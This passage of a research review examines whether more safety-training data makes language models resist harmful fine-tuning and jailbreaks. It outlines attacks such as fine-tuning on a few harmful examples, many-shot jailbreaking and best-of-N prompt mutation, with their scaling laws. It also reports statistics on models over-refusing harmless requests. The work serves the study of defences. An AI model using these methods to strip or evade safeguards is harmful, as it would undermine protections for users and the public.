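The first 250 examples removed about 44 points and the next 750 only another 7, a smooth curve with clear diminishing returns. Pham and colleagues also found that models refused more harmless requests as the number of safety examples grew. The safety data in these experiments was present while the model learned something else, so the results do not predict how long the safe behaviour would survive a later round of training without safety data.

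They also compared Meta's Llama 3 base model with its post-trained version, which already had safety training. After training with 50 safety examples mixed in, the base model scored 2.09 and the post-trained model 1.28 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. With 100 examples, the scores were 1.80 and 0.83. Post-training includes more than safety training, so the gap is only indirect evidence that earlier safety training helps, but it fits Hsiung and colleagues' finding that such training and mixed-in examples work well together on ordinary data.

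### Why ten examples can be enough, or far too few

Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data becomes less effective as the share of harmful data rises. Yi, Li and colleagues (*SafeGrad*, 2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, which Google had already trained to be safe, on 1,000 user examples and 100 safety examples. The task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. They varied the share of user examples that were harmful.

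| Harmful share of the user's data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without safety examples | 35% | 51% | 53% | 54% | 54% |
| ASR with 100 safety examples | 3% | 17% | 24% | 33% | 38% |

When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, there were two safety examples for every harmful one, and the defence worked almost perfectly. At 25 per cent, there were five harmful examples for every two safety examples, and the defence reduced the attack success rate by less than a third. The number of safety examples was the same throughout, so a number that is enough for one fine-tuning set can be too small for another.

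Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the gradients, the directions in which each set of examples would move the weights. They measured the angle between the gradient from the user's data and the one from the safety data. When the user's data was harmless, the gradients were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.02), so learning the task barely affected safety. When the data was entirely harmful, the similarity was −0.16, so learning from it partly undid the safety training.

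SafeGrad, their method, removes the part of the user's gradient that conflicts with safety. If g is the gradient from the user's data and s the gradient from the safety data, then whenever g · s is negative the method replaces g with

g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

The subtraction leaves a gradient perpendicular to s. To a first approximation, a small step along this gradient lets the model learn the task without making the safety examples less likely. The method then adds s, so each update also reinforces safety.

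SafeGrad also changes what the model learns from a safety example. It penalises differences between the probabilities that the model and a frozen copy from before fine-tuning give to every possible next token. Each example therefore carries much more information about how the original model behaved than it would in ordinary training on a refusal, which raises the probability of one particular reply.

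With 10 per cent harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6 per cent with ten safety examples, 3.5 with 20, 3.7 with 50 and 3.9 with both 100 and 200. Using more than 20 examples brought no further benefit. When the researchers kept the gradient correction but used ordinary training on refusals, the ASR was 31.5 per cent with ten examples, and they needed at least 100 to get comparable results.

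The frozen copy reflects all the safety training that Google gave the model, and the ten examples help preserve that training, so the result does not show that ten examples can replace a large safety dataset. The test conditions were also favourable, because the harmful examples, safety examples and test requests all came from BeaverTails or an expanded version of it, and the requests were probably similar in kind. The full method used nearly four times as much computing as plain fine-tuning, measured by GPU memory and time.

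All these defences need the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning. Someone who wants an open model to stay safe can mix in safety examples as a sensible precaution against accidental damage, but someone who wants to remove the model's safety will leave them out. In that case, only the safety data that the developer used before release matters, and Hsiung and colleagues found that having more of it helped least there.

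Even when the person fine-tuning a model cooperates by mixing in safety examples, a few are not always enough. Perin and colleagues also tried this on the Llama 2 model that had earlier been trained on 65,600 safety examples. Making safety examples 2.5 per cent of the data lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning on Dolly from 52 per cent to zero. Mixing three safety examples with 100 harmful ones lowered the rate only from 63 to 57 per cent.

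### Larger amounts and newer models

These experiments cover a narrow range of safety-set sizes. Hsiung and colleagues' largest set was less than eight times the size of their smallest, and Perin and colleagues' largest was about three times the size of their smallest. Neither study reports repeating the safety training with different random seeds. Perin and colleagues ran the identity-shifting attempt three times, but on the same trained models. Changing the seed alone can shift the result of a fine-tuning run by nearly ten points, so the smaller differences in both studies are unreliable.

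We can roughly extrapolate the Llama 2 results by assuming that the ASR falls by the same number of points each time the safety data grows tenfold. Going from 1,000 to 7,774 examples is about nine tenths of such a step on a logarithmic scale, so the 24-point fall after fine-tuning on Alpaca becomes 27 points per tenfold increase, and the 12-point fall after harmful fine-tuning becomes 14. Bringing the ASR down to 10 per cent would then take about 50,000 safety examples against Alpaca and about 60 million against the 100 harmful examples. Both estimates are unreliable because they extend a line far beyond the data from a single model. Still, 50,000 examples is fewer than Meta used for Llama 2, while a dataset of 60 million distinct harmful requests is hardly realistic.

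Larger safety sets do not appear to have worked much better in other Llama 2 models of the same size. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 64 per cent in the model with 7,700 safety examples and 63 per cent in Perin and colleagues' model with 65,600. Meta's chat model, with a safety set of about 100,000, gave answers with the most harmful grade to 80 per cent of Qi and colleagues' requests. The three studies used different tests, graders, strengths of fine-tuning and kinds of safety data, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models. But they make it unlikely that a tenfold increase in ordinary safety data would by itself protect a similar model from 100 harmful examples.

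Less is known about current frontier models. The largest model in the two experiments that varied the number of safety examples has 13 billion parameters, and most of the evidence comes from Llama 2, which was released in 2023. Hsiung and colleagues had to build their own safety-trained models because most developers do not publish how they made theirs. The companies behind the leading closed models do not disclose how many safety examples they use, so outside researchers cannot measure how durability varies with that number in those models. Researchers at Microsoft reported in February 2026 that training on a single prompt could undo the safety behaviour of 15 open models, several of them much newer than Llama 2.

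The evidence suggests that more safety data makes alignment harder to remove through ordinary fine-tuning, though the size of the benefit varies widely between models. Whether this holds for other kinds of later training is disputed, because Ji and colleagues found the opposite in experiments on how readily models return to what they learned in pretraining.

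## Does pretraining always outweigh safety data?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that a language model under further training drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency they call elasticity. The paper, which won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, combines a mathematical argument about dataset sizes with experiments, mostly on small models. The experiments support the claim that models quickly return to unsafe behaviour after training on unsafe replies. More surprisingly, models trained on more safe examples ended up less safe, but the closest later experiment did not reproduce this result.

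### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving likely text a short code and unlikely text a long one. Text with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so a reply with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a reply with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten. Training makes the training text more probable, which shortens its code. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, shortening the codes for pretraining text, safety data or later unsafe data can lengthen the codes for the other two.

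Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every path from the root spells out one reply. They assume that a model of limited size captures only the top layers, and they measure how well it has learned each dataset with a normalised compression rate:

γ = average code length − log M

M is the number of endings in the shortened tree, so log M would be the code length if every ending were equally likely. Subtracting log M makes different datasets comparable. A lower γ means the model has learned the dataset better.

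Call the number of tokens P for the pretraining data, A for the safety data and U for the unsafe data that comes later. The theorem uses two ratios, k = P/A and l = U/A, and applies when k is very large and l is very small. The project page at Peking University gives it as

dγ_A/dl = Θ(−k · dγ_P/dl)

The left side is how quickly the model's fit to the safety data worsens as the unsafe data grows, and dγ_P/dl is the same quantity for the pretraining data. Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor", so the fit to the safety data changes roughly k times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The minus sign is there because this version of the theorem assumes that the pretraining data already includes text like the unsafe data, so adding more unsafe data slightly improves the fit to pretraining. In another version without that assumption, both fits change in the same direction,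 with the same factor of k.

Ji and colleagues compare this with springs joined end to end. The same force acts on each spring, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness, so a soft spring stretches much further than a stiff one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the small safety dataset is the soft spring and takes nearly all the stretch.

### Two trillion tokens against ten million

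Suppose a model has 2 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 million tokens of safety data, so k is 200,000. Doubling the safety data to 20 million tokens halves k to 100,000, so one might expect the safe behaviour to wear off half as fast.

The proof doesn't support that conclusion. In the proof, when k is large, the safety data's compression changes in proportion to l/k, and the pretraining data's compression changes in proportion to l/k². Since l/k = (U/A)/(P/A) = U/P, the change for the safety data doesn't depend on A, the amount of safety data. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 unsafe examples of 200 tokens each (200,000 tokens in total), leaving out the constants of proportionality.

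| | 10 million safety tokens | 20 million safety tokens |
|---|---|---|
| k = P/A | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| l = U/A | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Change for safety data (l/k) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Change for pretraining data (l/k²) | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion |

Doubling the safety data halves the ratio only because it doubles the tiny change for the pretraining data, while the loss for the safety data stays the same. The spring analogy has a similar ambiguity. If the force is fixed, doubling the soft spring's stiffness halves its stretch. If the total stretch is fixed, doubling the stiffness only reduces the soft spring's share of it from 99.9995 to 99.999 per cent.

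An order-of-magnitude result like this can predict that the same disturbance will worsen a model's compression of safety data much more than its compression of pretraining data. It can't predict an attack success rate (ASR) or the number of harmful examples needed to reach a given rate, because it concerns code length and doesn't specify the constants. A model's code for safe replies could also get noticeably longer while the model still refused every request on a test.

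### Where the theorem departs from real training

The theorem describes a model trained on all its data together, with each dataset weighted by its size, but developers train models on different datasets in sequence. In a joint mixture, 200,000 unsafe tokens among 2 trillion would have almost no effect, yet in Qi and colleagues' study, ten harmful examples undid much of Llama 2's safety training. They had such a large effect because they came last, with no pretraining text or safety data alongside them. Timing also mattered for safety data. In Hsiung and colleagues' study, a few safety examples mixed into harmful fine-tuning protected the model better than thousands given beforehand, the opposite of what dataset size alone would predict.

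The ratio k probably also overstates how much pretraining competes with safety data. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with how an assistant should answer a harmful request, and a model can learn to refuse only in that situation. The safety data may therefore compete mainly with the small part of pretraining that resembles such a conversation. If all 2 trillion tokens counted equally against the safety data, it would be hard to explain how a few thousand examples could make a model refuse.

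The proof also assumes that every dataset follows a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, in which a few replies are very common and most are rare. This is doubtful for safety data, since refusals repeat the same phrases far more than web text does. Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the main limitation of their theory. They also say that cost prevented them from testing elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

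### The resistance and rebound experiments

Ji and colleagues split elasticity into two effects. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. Rebound is a post-trained model's quick return towards that behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction.

To test resistance, researchers trained three Llama base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, for one pass through each of three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the pass. They had each copy answer new prompts, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and later copies on earlier copies' answers. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies). A lower training loss means that the model assigns the training text a higher probability, so the models fitted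 the earlier answers more easily.

Some of the differences were tiny. For the two Llama 2 models trained on safe answers from BeaverTails, going back lowered the loss by between 0.3 and about 5 per cent. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so if the earlier copies wrote simpler or more repetitive answers, those answers would give a lower loss even without any tendency to return to pretraining. The experiment also doesn't vary the total amount of safety data, so it has little bearing on whether more of it helps.

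The rebound experiment does vary the amount of safety data. The researchers trained Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails. They then trained each version on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 unsafe answers. A separate model scored how harmful the replies to held-out prompts were, and the researchers used the average score as the result. A parallel test used positive and negative film reviews in place of safe and unsafe answers.

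Models trained on more safe examples started out safer. With a small amount of unsafe training, their scores dropped faster, then levelled off and ended worse than the scores of models trained on fewer safe examples. The pattern was the same for film reviews. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast drop to rebound, because the model is far from its pretrained behaviour, and the levelling off to resistance, because by then the model is close to it.

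The theorem applies only when there is far less unsafe data than safety data. The experiment meets this condition with 100 unsafe examples after 10,000 safe ones, but not with 2,000 unsafe examples after 1,000 safe ones. The scores after training on the largest amount of unsafe data are therefore poor tests of the theorem, whichever model does better.

The drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The researchers compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. On the film reviews, they also found elasticity in a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and when they reversed the training with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning.

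### Does more safety data make the loss worse?

A faster drop is consistent with other studies, because the safest model has the furthest to fall if all the models end near the same level. Hsiung and colleagues' safest Llama 2 model also fell furthest under harmful fine-tuning. The conflict is over the final score. Ji and colleagues' models ended worse with more safety data. In Hsiung and colleagues' study, the Llama 2 models ended somewhat better, while the Gemma and Qwen models showed little benefit or a slight loss. With more safety data, Perin and colleagues' Llama 2 ended worse after identity shifting but better after ordinary fine-tuning.

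The training method explains little of this. Ji et al. and Hsiung et al. both used supervised fine-tuning for safety, with requests from BeaverTails, and tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The later training data is a more promising explanation. Ji and colleagues reversed the safety training with unsafe answers from the same collection, BeaverTails, so the new examples directly contradicted the old ones. Ordinary examples contradict safety training much less, and other studies found the clearest benefit from more safety data when the later fine-tuning was ordinary. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hsiung and colleagues also used 100 harmful examples. But their harmful examples came from a different source than their safety examples, which were mixed with 52,000 ordinary conversations. Ji and colleagues used only BeaverTails for safety training. More training on it may have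 made their models better at answering that kind of question, so that they gave fuller harmful answers once the training reversed, though nobody has tested this directly.

Differences in scoring could make the results conflict even if the models behaved the same way. ASR is the share of replies that are harmful, while an average score also depends on how harmful each reply is. Suppose safe replies score 0. If a model gives 60 mildly harmful replies in a hundred, at −1 each, its ASR is 60 per cent and its average is −0.6. If another gives 40 severely harmful replies in a hundred, at −3 each, its ASR is 40 per cent and its average is −1.2. The second model looks safer by ASR but less safe by average score. Publishing both measures for the same replies would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

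The closest later experiment is in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026). They gave Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) base models some ordinary instruction tuning, then trained them on safe answers to BeaverTails requests for different numbers of steps, and then on unsafe answers. Averaged over three runs, safety fell rapidly to its level before the safety training, however long that training had lasted. The results confirm the fast return that Ji and colleagues found. But Ji and colleagues also found that more safety data made the outcome worse, while here longer safety training made no clear difference. Huang and colleagues varied the length of training on a set of 8,192 examples, so some of the additional training may have repeated the same examples.

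They also derived a formula for how safety changes during supervised fine-tuning. In its simplest form, for a reply of one token and with no learning carried over between different replies, it is

change in S ∝ S(1 − S) × [D − S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋]

S is the probability of a safe reply, and D is the effect of the new training data, which is negative when that data favours unsafe replies. N₊ measures how narrow the range of safe replies is, by summing the squares of their probabilities. It is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal and 0.1 if it gives each of ten refusals equally often. N₋ is the same measure for unsafe replies. Huang and colleagues call the last two terms, −S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋, the rebound force. It pushes hardest towards unsafe replies when the model is very safe and has few ways of refusing.

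According to the formula, the safest models should lose their safety slowly at first and faster later, because the factor S(1 − S) is about 0.01 when 99 per cent of replies are safe and 0.09 when 90 per cent are. The effect of more safety data also depends on whether it narrows or widens the range of safe replies. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues found that models trained on a single stock refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied replies, even when compared at the same level of safety.

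On balance, the evidence suggests that more safety data does not generally make a model worse. Most results on ordinary fine-tuning conflict with such a rule, and Huang and colleagues did not find this effect with unsafe answers from BeaverTails. However, their experiment also provides no evidence that longer safety training of the same kind will protect a model against training on unsafe answers.

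### Is it really a return to pretraining?

Longer pretraining could make safety training fragile without pulling the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. After instruction tuning, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the same model pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Ji and colleagues' main TinyLlama comparison covers almost the same range, so general fragility could explain the faster loss of safety there. General fragility should damage many abilities, whatever the model learned in pretraining, while elasticity should move the model's outputs specifically towards those of the pretrained model.

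In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this movement during benign fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 chat models on 3,000 ordinary examples from Dolly, choosing either those with the largest gradients, which would move the weights most, or those with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples often had short answers, as in classification, where the chat model would have written something longer. Training on them raised Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 2.1 to 18.4 per cent, while training on moderate-gradient examples raised it only to 5.8 per cent.

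The large-gradient examples also left Qwen2.5's outputs closer to the pretrained model's (a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18) and further from the original chat model's (0.25 compared with 0.17). KL divergence is zero when two models give the same probabilities. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. These results only weakly support elasticity. In the last layer, examples with larger gradients tended to push the weights more towards their pretrained values, but the correlations were modest, from 0.18 to 0.41, and the middle layers showed no such effect. Bach and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

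Even when a model's safety returns to its starting level, the model doesn't fully return to its earlier state. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on unsafe answers until its safety score was within half a percentage point of its level before safety training, then measured the probability it gave to the safe answers it had been trained on. In one run, the average probability per token was about 25 per cent for the model without safety training, 32 per cent for the model given 128 steps of it and 35 per cent for the model given 1,024. The other two runs gave nearly the same figures. A pull towards pretraining doesn't by itself explain why more of the effect of safety training remains when that training is longer.

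Because of these traces, models with longer original safety training recovered sooner when the researchers trained them on safe answers again. This could benefit a company that retrains its own model, but someone who has deliberately removed the safeguards from an open-weight model has no reason to restore them. Harmful training can have the same effect. When Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice and then corrected them with good advice, a few more steps on the harmful advice brought the bad behaviour back.

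## Does more safety data protect against jailbreak prompts?

More safety data clearly helps against jailbreak prompts with a fixed form, but it helps less when someone can keep lengthening or revising the prompt until it works. A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so resistance to it depends on whether a model that learned to refuse some requests also refuses similar ones on new topics or in unfamiliar wording.

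### From Llama 2 to Egida

Meta ran an early test of this for *Llama 2* in 2023. It trained six versions on the same helpfulness data, plus 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 or 100 per cent of its safety set of about 100,000 samples. A reward model, which scores replies roughly as human raters would, then graded their answers to risky and adversarial prompts. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. But the prompts came from Meta's own safety collection and probably resembled the training prompts, so the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

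People trying to provoke the model are a harder test, because they change tactics when something fails. Over several rounds of such testing and retraining, Meta's experts went from finding 1.8 prompts per person per hour that drew a violating reply from the 7-billion-parameter model to finding 0.45. Successive versions differed in more than their safety data, so the drop can't all be attributed to that data.

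Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on the amount of safety data in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They built the Egida dataset by rewriting 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics in many jailbreak styles, which produced 61,830 prompts. They then used DPO to further train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion. Each training example paired an unsafe answer the model itself had given with a safe answer from another model. The test prompts used topics and jailbreak styles absent from the training data.

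More examples made all four models safer, and the full training sets cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which improved roughly linearly as the data grew. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

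The early levelling-off may be because the researchers counted different versions of the same request as separate examples. The training sets had between 2,153 and 6,410 examples, depending on how often each model had failed, but Egida contains only 2,949 distinct requests. In the largest set, each request therefore appeared more than twice on average, in different jailbreak prompts. All four models had also already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiment measured the effect of adding more, and 2,000 examples might not be enough for a base model.

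### Prompts that adapt to the model

Egida's test prompts were fixed in advance. Some automated attacks use the model's responses to revise the prompt until the model complies, and a large amount of ordinary safety data can do very little against them. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. One was trained on WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts, many of them in jailbreak form. The table gives the share of replies that an automatic classifier judged unsafe.

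| Version | Average over eight test conditions | One adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model | 50% | 74% |
| 262,000 ordinary examples | 28% | 67% |
| 80,000 examples with a safety check | 10% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety check | 1% | 3% |

The versions in the last two rows learned to summarise their planned answer and check the summary against a safety policy before replying. This makes harm easier to spot because the answer to a disguised request is often not disguised itself. The supervised version was trained on prompts from the adaptive method in the table, though the test prompts were new. Against another adaptive method that was not in its training data, its ASR was 15 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the version trained on ordinary examples.

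Cao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 of the 80,000 examples. Training on 500 examples worked almost as well as training on the full set. They went through the small subsets fifteen times and the full set twice, so the model trained on 500 examples saw 7,500 counting repeats, compared with 160,000 for the full set. Presumably the model could already recognise harmful content, and 500 examples were enough to teach it when to check for it.

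### What a longer prompt can undo

Many-shot jailbreaking puts a large number of invented exchanges in the prompt, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and ends with the real request. The model picks up the pattern much as it would pick up a translation task from examples. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 the method failed completely with five exchanges and worked consistently with 256. Its success followed a power law:

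−E[log P(harmful reply | n exchanges)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left side is the average negative log-probability of the harmful reply, which falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as the prompt grows, and K sets its floor. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

C rose during supervised training and reinforcement learning for safety, but α did not fall. A hypothetical example shows how this affects the number of exchanges an attack needs. Suppose K is zero and the harmful reply must reach a typical probability of 50 per cent. The left side of the equation is then ln 2, or 0.693, so the number of exchanges needed is n = (C/0.693)^(1/α).

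| | C | α | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8 | 0.5 | 133 |
| Higher intercept | 16 | 0.5 | 533 |
| Gentler slope | 8 | 0.25 | about 17,700 |

In this example, doubling C makes the necessary prompt four times as long, while halving α makes it more than a hundred times as long. Quadrupling the length is an obstacle if the model can only read short prompts, but not if it can read several books at once. Anil and colleagues also found that combining the method with another kind of jailbreak could lower C. If it halved C, the requirement would drop from 533 exchanges back to 133, erasing the gain from doubling it.

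They also tried training the model on the attack itself, pairing prompts of up to ten exchanges with safe replies. When they tested it with up to 30 exchanges, the intercept had risen again but the slope had hardly changed. They suspect the slope is hard to change because the same power law appears when a model learns harmless tasks from examples in its prompt, so a defence that removed it might damage that useful ability.

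The researchers measured the curve at several stages of the same training runs. They didn't compare safety datasets of different sizes, so the conclusion that more data of the same kind wouldn't change the slope is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

Later work has shown that the slope can change. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 examples that combined many-shot prompts with safe replies and ordinary conversations. On prompts that push the model to insult the user, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, so lengthening the prompt no longer made the attack more effective. With 48 exchanges, the original model was highly susceptible, but the attack almost never worked on the retrained one. On one set of harmful questions, the slope remained slightly negative, and they projected that the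 attack would start working again at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens.

Prompt length may explain why the two studies disagree. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts of up to 65 exchanges and tested on at most 48, so no test prompt was longer than the longest training prompts. Anil and colleagues tested at three times the length they had trained on. If so, targeted data protects against prompts up to roughly the length it covers, and nobody has yet shown that the flat slope continues beyond that length.

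A safety example in the prompt may give some of the same protection without any training. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed safety demonstration at the end of the prompt substantially lowered the attack success rate in both open and commercial models. When Anil and colleagues put refusals at the start of a prompt with 205 exchanges, the rate fell only from 61 to 54 per cent. Position seems to matter in prompts much as it does in fine-tuning, where safety examples worked best alongside the harmful ones. However, only a company that runs the model can insert these examples into users' prompts.

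### Trying again and again

An attacker can also spend effort on repeated attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes a method that randomly changes a prompt until some version works. Its attack success rate (ASR) also followed a power law, with −log(ASR) proportional to N^(−b) after N attempts. The slope b was similar for many models, but the intercept varied a good deal.

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as k grows. At p = 1 per cent, it takes 69 attempts to reach even odds of a success. If safety training cuts p to 0.1 per cent, it takes 693. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold improvement on an ordinary safety test by making about ten times as many automated attempts, which may cost very little.

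Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the power law comes from averaging over many requests. A few have such a low p that the model keeps refusing them long after it has complied with the rest, which slows the rise in the average ASR. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had no such group. It eventually complied with every request in the test, and its ASR rose faster than a power law would allow. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) adds that for any finite set of requests, the curve changes from a power law to an exponential once only the hardest request is left.

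This suggests that the number of requests a model almost never answers, however often someone tries, is a better target for safety data than the average ASR. None of these studies varied the amount of safety data, so it is unknown whether more of it would increase that number. One defence, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when it begins to produce harmful content. It changed the slope somewhat compared with ordinary Llama 3, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *best of n jailbreaking*.

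### Do larger models need more?

Canale reanalysed public experiments by Howe and colleagues on adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks designed against it. The experiments used eight Pythia language models, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, converted into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. An attack succeeded if added text made the classifier give the wrong label. The computation needed to bring the attack success rate to 10 per cent or less grew in proportion to model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). The number of training examples needed fell as models got larger, in proportion to size to the power −0.42.

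A model ten times larger thus needed about four times the computation (10^0.60) and 38 per cent as many examples. Pretraining computation grew tenfold, so the defence's share of the total fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. However, the smaller models trained for more rounds, which probably made the computation they needed look higher and its growth with size look slower. Among the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval (−0.37 to 0.87) is too wide to support a conclusion.

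These were small classifiers with no refusals to protect, and training and testing used the same kind of attack. When the classifiers were instead trained on a weaker kind, none reached the target at any amount of training in the data, and the lowest ASR was between 15 and 35 per cent. Canale's exponent therefore describes how much training is needed to defend against a known attack.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a similar advantage for size in Meta's chat models, where the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter models to be about as safe. But size also seems to make refusal easier to override with many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues found that larger versions of Claude 2.0 learned faster from the examples in a prompt and so needed fewer of them to comply.

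### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the main drawback of adding safety data. It can also make jailbreak results look better than they are, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. When Meta tested different amounts of safety data for Llama 2, false refusals became more common as the amount increased. With the full set, the model wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary prompts, but a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

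Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that the effect of more safety data on refusals of harmless requests depends heavily on the model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model began refusing over 20 per cent of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests at close to 4,000 training examples. It was also the safest of the four models, so some of its resistance to jailbreaks may have come from refusing indiscriminately. With 50,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused up to 35 per cent of a broad set of such harmless requests and 70 per cent of a harder set. The larger Qwen model's refusals stayed stable even at 100,000 examples. The biggest datasets included requests that the researchers had not labelled by hand, so the quality of the data may have changed along with the quantity.

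The damage can be much worse than a few awkward refusals. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model in three ways on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies.

| Training | ASR on WildJailbreak | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| Safety data only, all weights | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
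| Safety data and 12,000 general examples, all weights | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Safety data only, small adapter | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

A score of 9.3 on a multiple-choice test with four options is well below what guessing would give. The model had probably stopped answering, which fits Mou and colleagues' observation that such models often refused harmless instructions. Mixing in general data restored the knowledge score but removed most of the protection on this set of jailbreak prompts, although the ASR on two other sets still fell to about 3 per cent. Training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model, on the same 4,000 examples largely avoided this trade-off.

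*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that models over-refuse partly because safety training ties refusal to wording that harmless requests share. The paper tests adding harmless training examples that contain the same wording. This reduced over-refusal, and the ASR on one test still fell from 84.6 to 9.7 per cent. Harmless examples that resembled the harmful data less closely lowered the ASR further but led to more refusals.

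The wording of the safe replies also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on bare refusals, on explanations of why a request is harmful, and on both together, using 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. At every size, the models trained only on explanations refused the fewest harmless requests. After the Llama model in Cao and colleagues' study learned to check its own answers, it refused 5 per cent of harmless test requests, down from 7 per cent, and the attack success rate fell from 50 to 10 per cent.

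## Is safety training only a few words deep?

Safety training can change the opening words of a reply far more than the rest. If thousands of training examples all teach the model to begin a refusal the same way, someone who changes or skips that opening may undo the effect of all of them. Measurements on models from 2023 and 2024 largely support this. They give less support to the claims that such models have learned nothing deeper about harm, or that more safety data of the same kind is useless.

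### Measuring token depth

Token depth is how far into a reply safety training has changed the model's choice of words. To measure it, researchers take a harmful request and a harmful answer, and give the base model and the safety-trained model the request plus the first few tokens of the answer. They compare the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token, then move one token further and repeat. The usual measure of the difference at position t is the KL divergence:

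D(t) = Σ p_aligned(v) × ln[p_aligned(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. D is large where the safety-trained model favours tokens that the base model thought unlikely.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes up to two choices in its reply. At position 1, it starts to either refuse or comply. If it starts to comply, then at position 2 it either continues or switches to refusing.

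| | Base model | Shallow safety training | Deep safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to comply | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Continues after starting | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Harmful reply overall | 85.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| D at position 1 | 0 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| D at position 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.38 |

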